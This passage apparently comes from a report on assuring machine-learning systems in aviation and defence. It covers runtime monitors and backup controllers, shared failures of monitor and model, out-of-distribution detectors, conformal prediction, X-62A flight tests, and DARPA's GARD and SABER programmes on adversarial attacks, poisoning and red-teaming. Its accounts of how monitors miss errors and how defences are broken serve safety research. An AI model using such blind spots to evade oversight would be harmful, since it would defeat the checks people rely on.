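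Applicants can instead keep whole sites out of the training data and measure performance on each, but a few hospitals, such as the three test sites in the FDA's draft guidance, are a small sample. Testing the system at the new site before use is more direct. By the Hoeffding formula given earlier, about 600 independent labelled images from that site are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate there is at most five percentage points higher than measured. To limit the share of missed cases equally tightly, the hospital needs about 600 patients who have the disease. If 1% of its patients have it, the hospital must collect and label images from about 60,000 people.

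## Monitors and backup systems around the model

Engineers can also assume that the model will sometimes be wrong and design the rest of the system to prevent an accident when it is. A simple, trusted component takes over when the model is about to do something dangerous. The regulator then needs strong evidence about the simple component and much less evidence about the model.

### A trusted controller in reserve

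In the 1990s, researchers proposed the Simplex architecture as a way to test complicated new controllers on safety-critical machines. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies it to deep learning, combining a high-performance controller that nobody has shown to be safe, a simple safe controller, and a runtime monitor that switches between them. For example, a neural network might fly a drone along an efficient route, while the safe controller can only level the wings and climb. This is enough because, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out, the safe controller doesn't need the same abilities as the one it replaces.

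ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2021), usually known as F3269, applies this design, which it calls run-time assurance, to drones. It may also suit some functions of crewed aircraft. The standard adds an input manager, which checks sensor data before the monitor uses them. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who helped write the standard, explain the reasoning behind it in *ASTM F3269*. The trusted parts need the same assurance level that the untrusted function would otherwise have needed. If a wrong command could destroy the aircraft, the monitor, switch and safe controller must all meet level A, which is feasible because they can be short conventional programs.

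Designers must also show that, at every operating point, a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing at some point, they must develop it or forbid operation there.

In return, developers should be able to replace the neural network after approval with little change to the certification. One example in the standard, contributed by an FAA software specialist, describes an autopilot that keeps learning in flight. EASA's current proposal rules out such learning.

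### One control cycle

Suppose a neural network flies a drone that must stay above a minimum altitude. Ten times a second, the system goes through these steps:

1. The input manager reads the altitude and descent rate from several sensors and rejects values that conflict.
2. The network proposes a command, such as a steeper descent.
3. The monitor predicts the drone's path if it obeys that command until the next check and the safe controller then takes over.
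4. If the predicted path stays above the minimum, the switch passes on the network's command. If not, it passes on the safe controller's command to level the wings and climb.

The switch has to act well before the drone reaches the limit. With a descent rate v, a delay t before the recovery starts and an upward acceleration a during it, the drone loses

v·t + v²/(2a)

An aircraft descending at 50 metres per second loses 30 metres during a 0.6-second delay before recovery starts. Recovering with an upward acceleration of 10 metres per second squared takes another 125 metres, for a total of 155. If the network can also steepen the dive during the delay, adding 5 metres per second to the descent rate every second, the total rises to 171 metres. With a margin for wind and sensor error, designers might set the threshold 200 metres above the minimum altitude.

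The 2017 version of the standard divides the delay into the time needed to process sensor data, make the decision and start the manoeuvre. Each recovery manoeuvre needs its own calculation. The threshold can vary with the descent rate, because a fixed threshold of 200 metres would keep the drone needlessly high in a gentle descent. At 5 metres per second, the drone needs only about 7 metres to recover.

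In the traditional design, the safe controller stays in charge permanently once it has taken over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) returns control to the network when it is safe to do so, and retrains the network on the commands that caused the switch. ASTM's standard also allows control to return, but designers have to prevent rapid switching back and forth.

Some systems have no simple controller that engineers can verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) replaces that verification with checks during operation. The system accepts a new command only if it has a complete plan for staying safe afterwards. Otherwise it follows the last plan that passed the check. Mehmood and colleagues proved that this prevents collisions in groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks, even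 though the networks sometimes give unsafe commands. The proof depends on an accurate model of how the aircraft move.

### When the model and the monitor fail together

The system fails when the model makes an error and the monitor misses it:

P(system fails) = P(model errs) × P(monitor misses the error, given that the model errs)

If a model errs once in 1,000 cases and its monitor misses 1% of those errors, the system fails once in 100,000 cases. If the monitor instead misses half of the errors, because many of the same inputs cause both to fail, the system fails once in 2,000 cases.

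Even a small overlap between the causes of model errors and monitor failures can greatly increase the system's failure rate. If 5% of the model's errors come from causes, such as fog, that always make the monitor fail too, and the monitor misses 1% of the rest, it misses nearly 6% in total. The failure rate is then about one in 17,000, six times the rate without the overlap.

A backup system developed separately from the main one can still fail on the same inputs. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. In a million tests, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Two neural networks trained on the same images have even more in common. A monitor that uses a different sensor is a better choice, because fog that obscures a camera's view doesn't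 affect satellite positioning.

Testers have to measure a monitor's miss rate on the model's real errors. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses no more than 1% of them, they need to test it on about 300 errors and find that it catches every one. If the model errs once in 1,000 cases, collecting 300 errors takes about 300,000 labelled cases. Creating errors artificially would take less work, but the result would be weak evidence of how the monitor handles the errors that occur in service.

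### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

A camera model is harder to monitor than altitude because the monitor has no correct answer to compare with the model's output. Many designs instead try to detect out-of-distribution inputs, on which the model is more likely to be wrong.

The simplest detector raises an alarm when the model's confidence is low. This would have helped little with the military targeting model described earlier, whose confidence was high even when it was wrong. Another detector raises an alarm when the network's features for a new image are far from its features for the training images. A third trains several models and raises an alarm when their predictions differ.

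Density detectors, which seem the most principled approach, use a separate model to estimate how probable an image is. Nalisnick and colleagues found in 2019 that these estimates can be badly wrong. Models trained on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles rated pictures of house numbers as more probable than CIFAR-10 photographs.

None of these detectors is guaranteed to catch unfamiliar inputs, because each assumes that such an input will affect the quantity it measures. Developers can set the false alarm rate using familiar images, but they can't set the miss rate because they don't have the unfamiliar images that will arrive in service.

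In the 2023 version of OpenOOD, a benchmark for these detectors, a method called ASH had an AUC of about 0.96 on unfamiliar pictures that were very different from ImageNet's, but only about 0.78 on ones that resembled ImageNet's classes. An AUC of 0.78 means that if we pick one familiar and one unfamiliar picture at random, the familiar one gets the more suspicious score about 22% of the time. Newer detectors may do better, but the harder test is closer to the conditions for a runway camera, since a wet runway looks much like a dry one.

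Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss some of the model's errors. If the training data include many approaches into a low sun and the model still fails on them, the detector will not raise an alarm, because the images are familiar. It may also stop the model on an unfamiliar snowy runway that the model would have recognised.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction does have a guarantee. Instead of one answer, the system gives a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, 1 − α. It works with any model:

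1. Collect n labelled examples that the developers did not use in training.
2. Give each example a score of 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the right answer. High scores mean bad predictions.
3. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new input, include every answer whose score would be at most q.

With 999 examples and α = 0.1, q is the 900th score. If q is 0.7, the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.3. If the model gives "runway" 0.55, "motorway" 0.35 and "field" 0.10, the set contains "runway" and "motorway". A monitor can alert the pilot whenever the set contains more than one answer.

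If the new example comes from the same source as the 999 others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions in the combined list. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900, in which case the set includes the right answer. This holds however bad the model is, although a bad model will produce large, unhelpful sets.

The assumption fails under distribution shift or when an attacker chooses the input. The guarantee is also an average, so if a tenth of approaches are in fog, the sets could contain the right answer on 95% of clear approaches and only 45% of foggy ones and still average 90%. Developers can calculate a separate q for fog if they have enough foggy examples.

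A more important limitation for a monitor is that the guarantee applies to all sets taken together, while the system acts without an alert only when a set contains a single answer. Suppose 600 of 1,000 images produce one answer and 400 produce two. If the right answer is missing from 100 sets, all of them single-answer sets, the system is wrong on one in six of the images it acts on without an alert.

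Low error rates also require a lot of data. For α = 1/100,000, developers need at least 99,999 labelled examples. With fewer, the method has to include every possible answer.

### The cost of false alarms

False alarms can be a problem even if they only make the system more cautious. Researchers often test detectors at a setting that rejects 5% of familiar images. For a camera that takes ten pictures a second, that means one false alarm every two seconds on average. Designers can require an alarm to persist for three pictures in a row, but this delays the response by another 0.2 seconds, during which a drone descending at 50 metres per second drops another 10 metres.

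Suppose the model errs on one in 1,000 approaches, and designers reduce the monitor's false alarms to 1% of approaches. If the monitor catches 99% of errors, then over 100,000 approaches it raises 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only 9% of its alarms are correct. If the pilot abandons the landing at every alarm, nearly all of the extra fuel use and delay is unnecessary.

Pilots may start to ignore the alarms. If they disregard one in five, the system fails once in 4,800 approaches instead of once in 100,000, even though the monitor is as accurate as before. In the 2017 version of its standard, ASTM urged manufacturers to minimise nuisance triggers because they undermine users' confidence. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, the existing collision-avoidance system, TCAS II, often raises false alerts that add to pilots' workload.

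In medicine, the backup is usually a doctor or nurse with other patients to treat. About one alert in eight from the original Epic sepsis model was correct, so a doctor who takes five minutes to check each flagged patient would spend about 40 minutes for each case found. A monitor can also cause needless referrals, as in the Thai eye clinics. Hospitals should count the staff time and referrals a monitor causes as well as the errors it catches.

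### A safety net for collision avoidance

Developers can find every error in some small systems before deployment. In August 2026, researchers at the German Aerospace Center published *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, which tests this idea on HCAS and VCAS, two simplified open-source relatives of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system. HCAS advises pilots on when to turn, and VCAS advises them on when to climb or descend. A large table already specifies the right advice for each system.

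The researchers trained small neural networks to reproduce the tables, then ran them on every entry. They stored each input that produced wrong advice, along with the correct advice, in a smaller table called the safety net. In flight, the system first checks whether the current input is in the safety net. If it is, the system gives the stored advice, and otherwise it uses the network. This monitor can't miss an error on any input in the original tables, because the developers have already tested them all.

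| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Inputs checked | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Networks' advice correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size with safety net | 4.8 MiB | 223 MiB |
| Average time per answer on a desktop processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

Both fit in the 512 megabytes of a current flight management computer and run far faster than the one answer per second that collision avoidance requires. The researchers argue that the design meets several of EASA's objectives, including the one on generalisation bounds, because the error on the listed inputs is zero. A less accurate network would need a larger safety net, but the safety net would be just as correct.

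The saving in memory is less convincing. The researchers compare their systems with a table for ACAS Xu that needs at least 4 GiB, but HCAS and VCAS are much smaller problems. Their systems need only the best advice for each input, which fits in one byte, so a plain list would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the networks and safety nets together. They estimate that better encoding would shrink the VCAS system to about 20 MiB. Compression could matter more for the full ACAS Xu, which they estimate has about 1.2 billion inputs for each part of the system, but they didn't test their method at that scale.

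The method also works only if developers can list every input and know the right answer for each, which rules out models that take camera images. The guarantee covers only the listed inputs, so the system rounds real measurements to the nearest listed input. HCAS has 41 values for the direction of the other aircraft, about nine degrees apart, so rounding can shift it by more than four degrees. An earlier version of the method proved agreement over continuous ranges instead of single points, but only for one pair of aircraft speeds and one moment in the encounter. If the original table is wrong or a sensor fails, the advice can still be dangerous.

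### The X-62A

The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to try out experimental controllers. In September 2023, AI agents flew it in dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

The aircraft's protection system dates from the 1990s. According to The Air Current, it monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a human safety pilot. The school's chief test pilot said this kept every flight "low risk", meaning no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying.

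The AI agents learned by flying billions of simulated engagements. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reported that the simulations at first had no rule against overloading the aircraft's structure, and that developers added one before the real flights. In the 21 flights before the dogfights, the pilots never had to take control from the AI. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because even if all 21 flights had been equally demanding, they would show with 95% confidence only that pilots need to intervene in fewer than about 13% of flights.

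A safety trip ends the test and startles the pilot. In September 2024, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tried a smoother method on the X-62A. Their software repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and calculates h, the smallest safety margin along the way. It then mixes the pilot's command with the backup command:

command = (1 − λ) · pilot's command + λ · backup command, where λ = e^(−βh)

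The constant β sets how early the software intervenes. With a large margin, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. When the margin reaches zero, λ is 1 and the backup has full control.

Pilots deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force (the load on the aircraft and its crew). Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 test points. The aircraft stayed within its altitude and position limits, but the measured g-force exceeded the limit by fractions of a g because the controls responded in a more complex way than the software modeled. The software also intervened earlier than necessary near the minimum altitude, and the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against a limit.

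A human pilot flew the aircraft in these flights, so they tested the safety software but not its combination with a neural network. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a related method on a simulated X-62A flown by a neural network. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) analysed a hypothetical flight test of a network backed up by a filter of this kind, the aircraft's own safety trips and a safety pilot.

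Newer experiments give the AI more to do. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes flights in April 2026 in which AI agents used live infrared data to intercept another aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts over eight flights. Limits on altitude and g-force can stop an agent from crashing the aircraft, but they can't detect when it is chasing the wrong target.

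### Perception without a check or a fallback

The main objection to monitors and backup systems is that they work only if engineers can check a safety condition and have something safe to fall back on. The X-62A has both, because instruments measure its speed and altitude and a trained pilot can take over. But to check whether a camera model has missed a pedestrian, a monitor would have to find the pedestrian itself, and if a simple, trusted program could do that, nobody would need the model.

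The problem also affects monitors of flight controllers. A monitor that checks altitude against a limit may get the altitude from the same learned camera model as the controller. A wrong estimate can then make both treat a dangerous descent as safe. ASTM's standard requires the input manager to check such untrusted data for consistency before the monitor uses them, which is difficult without another source of altitude data.

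The system may also have no safe fallback. A car can stop, but stopping in the fast lane of a motorway is dangerous. An aircraft can abandon a landing and climb away, but it can't keep doing so if it is short of fuel. For an air defence system under attack, holding fire may be the most dangerous choice.

Nagarajan and colleagues argue that run-time assurance can cover more than flight control, including software that combines sensor data. They are right where a second source of information exists. For example, a satellite position can show that a detected runway is false, and a radar can confirm the distance to a vehicle. But the standard requires designers to forbid operation wherever they lack a monitor or a recovery function. For a system that depends on one camera, this could exclude the conditions in which it would be most useful.

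### Learned functions in civil aircraft

As far as public accounts show, the learned function that has come closest to approval in civil aircraft avoids this problem by having a modest role. It is a camera system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft, developed by Daedalean, the company that worked with EASA on visual landing. Future Transport-News' *Behind the Scenes* explains that it can detect gliders, drones and other aircraft that don't broadcast their position. Without a broadcast, there may be no second source to check the network against. But if the network misses a glider, a pilot who keeps looking outside is no worse off than without the system, although pilots who come to rely on the warnings may look less.

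The avionics company Avidyne, Daedalean's partner, applied to the FAA for approval in December 2021. Warwick reported in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* that the companies expected approval by early 2025. By June 2025, the regulators had completed two of four audits and the expected date had moved to the end of the year, according to sponsored content in the aviation news outlet AIN (2025). The companies were seeking approval at level C, the highest level EASA will initially accept for a learned component.

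In August 2025, Destinus announced that it would buy Daedalean and use the technology in its unmanned aircraft, according to the pilots' association AOPA. It is unclear whether the regulators have since approved the traffic system. In September 2026, EASA still described AI assistance for aircrew as something the industry was exploring.

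## How public funding shapes the research

One explanation for the gap between robustness research and what regulators and testers need is that funders paid researchers to solve the wrong problems. A good test case is GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception), a four-year programme that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced in 2019 and wound down in 2024. Its manager, Bruce Draper, said in the Open Source Initiative's 2023 podcast *How to secure AI systems* that, as far as he knew, it was the largest project of its kind.

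DARPA has no laboratories of its own. It publishes a call for proposals that describes a problem, pays the teams it selects, and has separate evaluators assess their work. Towards the end of a programme, it looks for a transition partner, an organisation that will use or maintain the results. Programme managers serve for at most five years, and DARPA then moves on to other subjects, so a tool needs a new owner if it is to remain maintained.

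### The problem DARPA set

DARPA (2019) introduced GARD with the example of a self-driving car that mistakes an altered stop sign for a 45 mph speed limit sign. The call, DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), set a threat model in which an attacker tampers with either the training data or the inputs to a finished model. The attacker may know everything about the model, be able only to query it, or know almost nothing. Every team had to defend models that classify or locate objects in still images, as well as models for sound, video or both, as the team chose.

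Much of what DARPA asked for in its call went beyond what researchers were doing at the time. DARPA complained that most of them altered digital images already inside the system, used datasets that were too simple, and assumed attackers with unlimited computing power. It required image collections at least as large as ImageNet and at least one physical-world test in each phase. It also pointed out that adversarial training protects only against the kinds of changes chosen in advance.

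GARD's exclusions were just as important. DARPA ruled out attacks on military systems and any extension to military datasets, because GARD was basic research. It also ruled out robustness to ordinary noise, because an attacker can reliably produce inputs that would almost never occur by chance, as in the toy runway classifier described earlier. That is a sound reason to study attacks separately, but the exclusions meant that a team couldn't earn any credit for a model that still found a missile launcher through haze or with a new sensor.

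DARPA also told teams not to invent attacks. GARD would rely "exclusively on published attacks", which the evaluators would adapt to each test. This kept the teams working on defence, but it weakened the evidence the tests could produce. GARD's evaluators could use the attack that defeats the colour-rounding defence described earlier, because it was public by 2018. But defeating the next unusual defence may require an attack that nobody has published.

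### How DARPA scored a defence

The call defined two scores from four accuracy figures. N is a model's accuracy when nobody attacks it, and P is its accuracy under attack with no defence. M is the accuracy under attack with the new defence, and B is the accuracy under attack with an existing defence, such as standard adversarial training.

success rate = (M − P) / (N − P)

improvement over the existing defence = (M − P) / (B − P)

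Suppose an attack lowers a model's accuracy from 90% to 10%. The existing defence raises it to 40%, and a new one raises it to 74%. The new defence recovers 64 of the 80 lost points, a success rate of 0.8. The existing defence recovers 30 points, so the improvement is 64/30, or about 2.1.

| Target (success rate, improvement) | Phase 1, 12 months | Phase 2, 18 months | Phase 3, 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
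| Images | 0.3, 1.3 | 0.7, 2 | 0.95, 3 |
| Sound and video | 0.3, 1.3 | 0.7, 10 | 0.95, 100 |

These targets were ambitious. The leading ImageNet model on RobustBench is 62.1% accurate under attack, and the best ordinary model is 91% accurate when not attacked. If attacks reduce the ordinary model's accuracy to zero, the success rate is 0.68, which is below GARD's target for its second phase. GARD's tests used different attacks, so the comparison is rough.

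The improvement score also depends heavily on how bad the existing defence is. In the example above, even a perfect defence would score only 80/30, or 2.7, which is below the final target of 3 for images. For sound and video, a perfect defence could reach 100 only if the existing one recovered less than 1% of the lost accuracy.

A team could have met the final success-rate target without producing the evidence a safety assessor needs. In the example, a success rate of 0.95 means 86% accuracy under attack, so the model would still get about one in seven attacked inputs wrong. Neither score includes the defended model's accuracy on unattacked inputs, where adversarial training usually does the most harm. DARPA also planned to consider other measures, including computing time, energy use and false alarms.

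GARD's testing arrangements were stronger than its scores. DARPA did not let an organisation it paid to build defences also build the testbed, and a separate government evaluator designed the scenarios. Few academic papers on defences have comparable independence, because researchers normally test the defences they propose. However, GARD's teams got "ample notice" of the scenarios, whereas under the Pentagon's later test manual, testers withhold their data from developers.

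DARPA's summaries of GARD and the interviews with its managers describe the tools and the lessons but don't give any team's score against these targets, so an outsider can't tell from them whether the defences improved as much as DARPA had asked.

### The tools that came out of GARD

DARPA (2021) announced the release of four resources for anyone to use:

- Armory, a testbed that runs a defence against known attacks in repeatable scenarios;
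- the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a software library of attacks and defences;
- APRICOT, a dataset for testing object detectors against physical patches, such as a printed sticker that hides an object from the model;
- a set of deliberately broken defences from Google, on which researchers can practise finding faults.

Draper explained that ART is for people who build models and Armory is for people who test them. IBM had created ART before GARD, and the programme extended it. Google's practice set was a response to a pattern DARPA had noticed across the field, in which researchers believe a defence works against many attacks and then find that it fails when an attack changes slightly.

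GARD had about 15 partners. According to Draper, universities developed most of the defence algorithms, while companies such as IBM, MITRE and Two Six Technologies did most of the work on testing. He said testing "tends not to happen in academia". If he is right, a programme that paid only universities would probably have produced more defences and fewer ways to check them.

Draper, GARD's manager, hoped that developers would share a toolbox through which new defences could spread quickly, because he did not expect anyone to find one defence that would be "perfect forever". He also said that practice was ahead of theory. Users of machine learning have no equivalent of the way encryption users can work out how much security a longer key gives them. A sound theory of defence was the first of the three objectives in GARD's call, and Draper said there was "still a long way to go".

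### What happened after the transfer

In March 2024 Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, said the agency had given some of the GARD programme's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which could adapt them for military use. He said GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both physical attacks and added noise patterns. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* reported his remarks and the Pentagon's last budget requests for GARD, which were $10 million for fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025 because the work was ending as planned.

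Funding figures for individual teams are incomplete. Intel (2020) called its contract with Georgia Tech a "four-year, multimillion-dollar" effort. DARPA also awarded $3.1 million to researchers at the University of Maryland and George Mason University for defences against evasion and poisoning, according to UMIACS's *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks*.

Turek's statement shows that the office received the tools, but it doesn't identify any vehicle, weapon or targeting system tested with them. DOT&E's *GARD* (2022), a project notice from the Pentagon's operational test office, shows that testers knew about the tools two years earlier, but not whether they used them. Testers had a reason to use the tools by December 2024, when the test manual requiring poisoning and evasion tests took effect.

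The evidence of use outside the military is slightly better. Draper said that an open-source foundation had recently promoted ART to its list of "graduated" projects because of its activity and growing number of users. He expected IBM to continue with ART after 2024 and Two Six Technologies to continue with Armory. But activity around a library doesn't show that any product became safer, and many of the users may be researchers using it to write papers.

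Companies were ready to maintain the toolbox and testbed after the funding ended. A defence algorithm from a university team has no company to maintain it unless someone adds it to the toolbox. The choice of partner therefore favoured tools that suit many users over work on one difficult application, such as a camera for recognising vehicles in the desert.

### SABER and the missing field evidence

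In March 2025, a year after the GARD transfer, DARPA asked for proposals for its next programme on the subject, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). In *SABER*, the agency questioned how much the laboratory results meant, stating that adversarial attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", so it considers the security risks of AI on the battlefield "largely unknown".

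DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains why attacks that work in a laboratory may not work in the field. In a laboratory, researchers control all the data and can inspect the model's internals. An enemy would have to place an adversarial patch where a moving drone will see it, in unknown light and from an unknown angle, often without knowing which model the drone uses.

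DARPA's statement concerns military operations, but Draper believed that criminals had already used such attacks elsewhere. He told the Open Source Initiative that malware makers had fooled an AI-based detector and attacked its customers as early as 2017. He seems to have meant Cylance, but Raff and colleagues attribute that case to researchers, so his anecdote may be wrong about who carried out the attack.

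DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) sets out rules that differ from GARD's on nearly every point. SABER funds a red team, a group that acts as the enemy.

| | GARD | SABER |
|---|---|---|
| Main product | Defences, and tools for testing them | A red team and its attack tools |
| Systems under test | General tasks with images, sound and video | Military ground vehicles and drones |
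| Attacks | Published ones only | New ones, which may use hacking or electronic warfare |
| Improving the defender's robustness | The central aim | Out of scope, though the defenders get feedback |
| Publication | Open to everyone | Only after DARPA's approval |
| Who can take part | Universities and companies, including foreign ones | People with a secret clearance, for the field exercises |

SABER also covers the system around the model. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model". An enemy can also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors, the data links or the process that supplies training data. The vehicles carry several sensors, so a patch that fools the camera may have no effect if the lidar, which measures distance with laser light, still detects the obstacle.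 In the exercises, the red team gets varying amounts of information about its target, up to full knowledge of the model. The organisers judge the team by how much it degrades both the vehicle's behaviour and the decisions of the person supervising the vehicle.

In the 24-month programme, the teams plan for four months, spend nine attacking ground vehicles, and then repeat the exercises with drones. Each field exercise lasts at least a week, and early ones establish a baseline. The design is based on the hypothesis that a red team with the newest techniques can assess these systems more effectively than a team without them (DARPA, 2025). Unlike most statements about the threat, this hypothesis is one the exercises can test.

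DARPA awarded BAE Systems $3.9 million in February 2026 (*BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026). Kitware, a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May and is developing physical attacks (Kitware, 2026). Neither announcement includes results. Kitware's work will continue until 2028 if the contract runs its full term, and any findings will need DARPA's approval before public release.

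SABER's results could settle a dispute that laboratory work can't. Raff and colleagues' cost calculation depends on how many inputs are attacks, and nobody knows how many successful attacks an enemy could carry out against military systems. If SABER's team defeats the vehicles easily, the case for robust models becomes much stronger. If the team fails, the threat may be smaller than the papers suggest, although one team's failure on two kinds of vehicle doesn't prove that a hostile state would fail too.

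SABER does not cover generative AI. Bastian noted that industry red teams concentrate on language models and do not test the older kinds of model inside military vehicles, so DARPA is paying for work that companies have little reason to do. But neither SABER nor the test manual covers the planning assistants that the Pentagon is now adopting.

### Programmes that start from the whole system

Before GARD, DARPA was already funding a different approach through Assured Autonomy. This programme aimed at "continual assurance" of autonomous systems that contain learned components, in which engineers keep updating the assurance evidence while the system is in use. According to DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), the programme received $15.7 million in fiscal 2018 and $17.5 million in 2019, and the agency requested $25.6 million for 2020. Its methods included formal verification,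 testing in simulation, and algorithms that enforce safety limits while a system learns. DARPA also wanted tools that generate parts of an assurance case automatically from a system's design.

These aims are close to what aviation regulators and military testers ask for. DARPA's 2020 request for Assured Autonomy was about as large as the $26.1 million it requested for Explainable AI, a well-known programme on models that give reasons for their answers. That one-year request was more than ten times the whole budget of EASA's MLEAP project. One of Assured Autonomy's test problems, an aircraft that taxis by camera, has since become a common example in verification research. The budget papers show what DARPA intended, but not whether any regulator accepted the resulting evidence.

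Other public funders have also started from the system instead of from small changes to its inputs. The US National Science Foundation opened its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme in 2023 with $20 million, partly from the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, for research on learned systems whose safety can be established with high confidence. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, which aims for AI systems that act only after a checked mathematical proof, based on a model of the world, shows that the risk stays below a set limit. As with the generator networks described earlier, the proof is reliable only to the extent that the model is accurate.

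In France, future users of the research helped to choose the problems. Confiance.ai, a four-year programme that began in 2021 with €45 million, brought manufacturers such as Airbus, Renault and Thales together with research institutes to develop methods for industrial products. DEEL, a partnership between Toulouse and Quebec, also combines companies and academics, and has released open-source software, including a library for conformal prediction. Research that involves manufacturers is more likely to address realistic problems, because manufacturers have products to get approved, but their involvement does not determine what the regulator will accept.

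### Budgets in 2025 and 2026

The Department of Defense requested $17.2 billion for basic research, applied research and advanced technology development in fiscal 2025, 3.4% less than it had requested the year before. The Computing Research Association judged in *Department of Defense FY 2025 Request* (2024) that all three did badly. DARPA was an exception, with a 2025 request of $4.37 billion, up 6% from the $4.12 billion it had in 2024, according to *FY25 Defense Priorities* from APLU, an association of public universities.

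The budget line that paid for Assured Autonomy fell from $464 million in 2022 to $318 million in 2024, then rose to $365 million in 2025, according to HigherGov's *Information & Communications Technology*, a page on a site that tracks government spending. The page shows a request of zero for 2026. That could be a cut, but DARPA may have moved the work elsewhere, as it did in 2019 with a computer chip programme from the same line.

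Such totals are a poor guide to spending on robustness. In the 2020 request, Assured Autonomy accounted for about 6% of its budget line, and most of the rest went to cybersecurity. The line's total could therefore move in the opposite direction from spending on safe learned systems. DARPA had planned GARD as a four-year programme, so the end of its funding is not evidence of a cut.

### Whether funding explains the gap

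DARPA's call for proposals for GARD gives this explanation some support. DARPA measured theorists' progress partly by publishable papers, and measured defences by their accuracy compared with an older one. It left out military data and ordinary noise. A team that met every target would still have had little to offer an EASA applicant concerned about snow or a military tester concerned about a new sensor.

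The timing suggests that funding is not the main cause. According to DARPA, the field was already preoccupied with tiny changes to still images in 2019, before GARD had funded any work. The agency then pushed for independent evaluation, physical attacks, larger datasets and limits on computing. It was also funding Assured Autonomy, whose aims matched regulators' needs much better. EASA went further by writing MLEAP's brief around its own certification objectives, but the guarantees it wanted for images and speech are still mostly unavailable. MLEAP was small, so a larger project might have done better, but its difficulties suggest that the problem is hard even when the funder asks for the right thing.

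Academic publishing provides another explanation, with somewhat better evidence. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) examines a defence that it describes as "obviously insecure", although a leading security conference had accepted it. An attack that could change each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range reduced the defended model's accuracy to zero. According to the paper, hundreds of new defences appear each year, and prestigious conferences had accepted similarly broken ones before. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 defences, which were all the ones they had initially selected. However, they did not choose the defences at random, and they acknowledged that many of the underlying techniques might have merit.

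These cases show that reviewers accept defences without strong tests. A researcher gains a publication when a defence appears to work, and may gain nothing from spending another six months trying to break it. This incentive would produce many fragile defences whoever paid for the research, but funding agencies can reinforce it if they judge applicants by their publications.

Secrecy is a more serious obstacle for military uses. GARD could share everything because it avoided military data. SABER can test realistic vehicles, but its participants need clearances for the exercises and permission to publish. Many people on university teams can't meet those conditions, so much of the academic community will have to keep using public images. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks* reported in early 2022 that a related programme would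 address the military more specifically, which suggests that DARPA divided the work this way on purpose. The division protects military secrets but keeps evidence about real failures from many of the people who design the methods.

Companies could pay for realistic research themselves, and the largest have far more money than these programmes. Draper thought that Silicon Valley had done little on defence because most of its products were not safety-critical. A bad film recommendation annoys a customer but does not endanger their life, as disabled brakes can. His explanation is plausible and fits the company survey that Raff and colleagues cite, but it is one manager's opinion and the survey was small.

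Most of the evidence that funding steered the field as a whole comes from call texts, budget requests and the recollections of people who ran the programmes. A proper test would compare papers from funded and unfunded teams in the same years, and count how many used physical attacks, data from new sites or an independent evaluator. If teams funded by DARPA's GARD programme used these methods no more often than others, its push for realism had little effect on the research. If they used them much more often, a lack of such funding elsewhere may explain part of the gap between research methods and robustness requirements.
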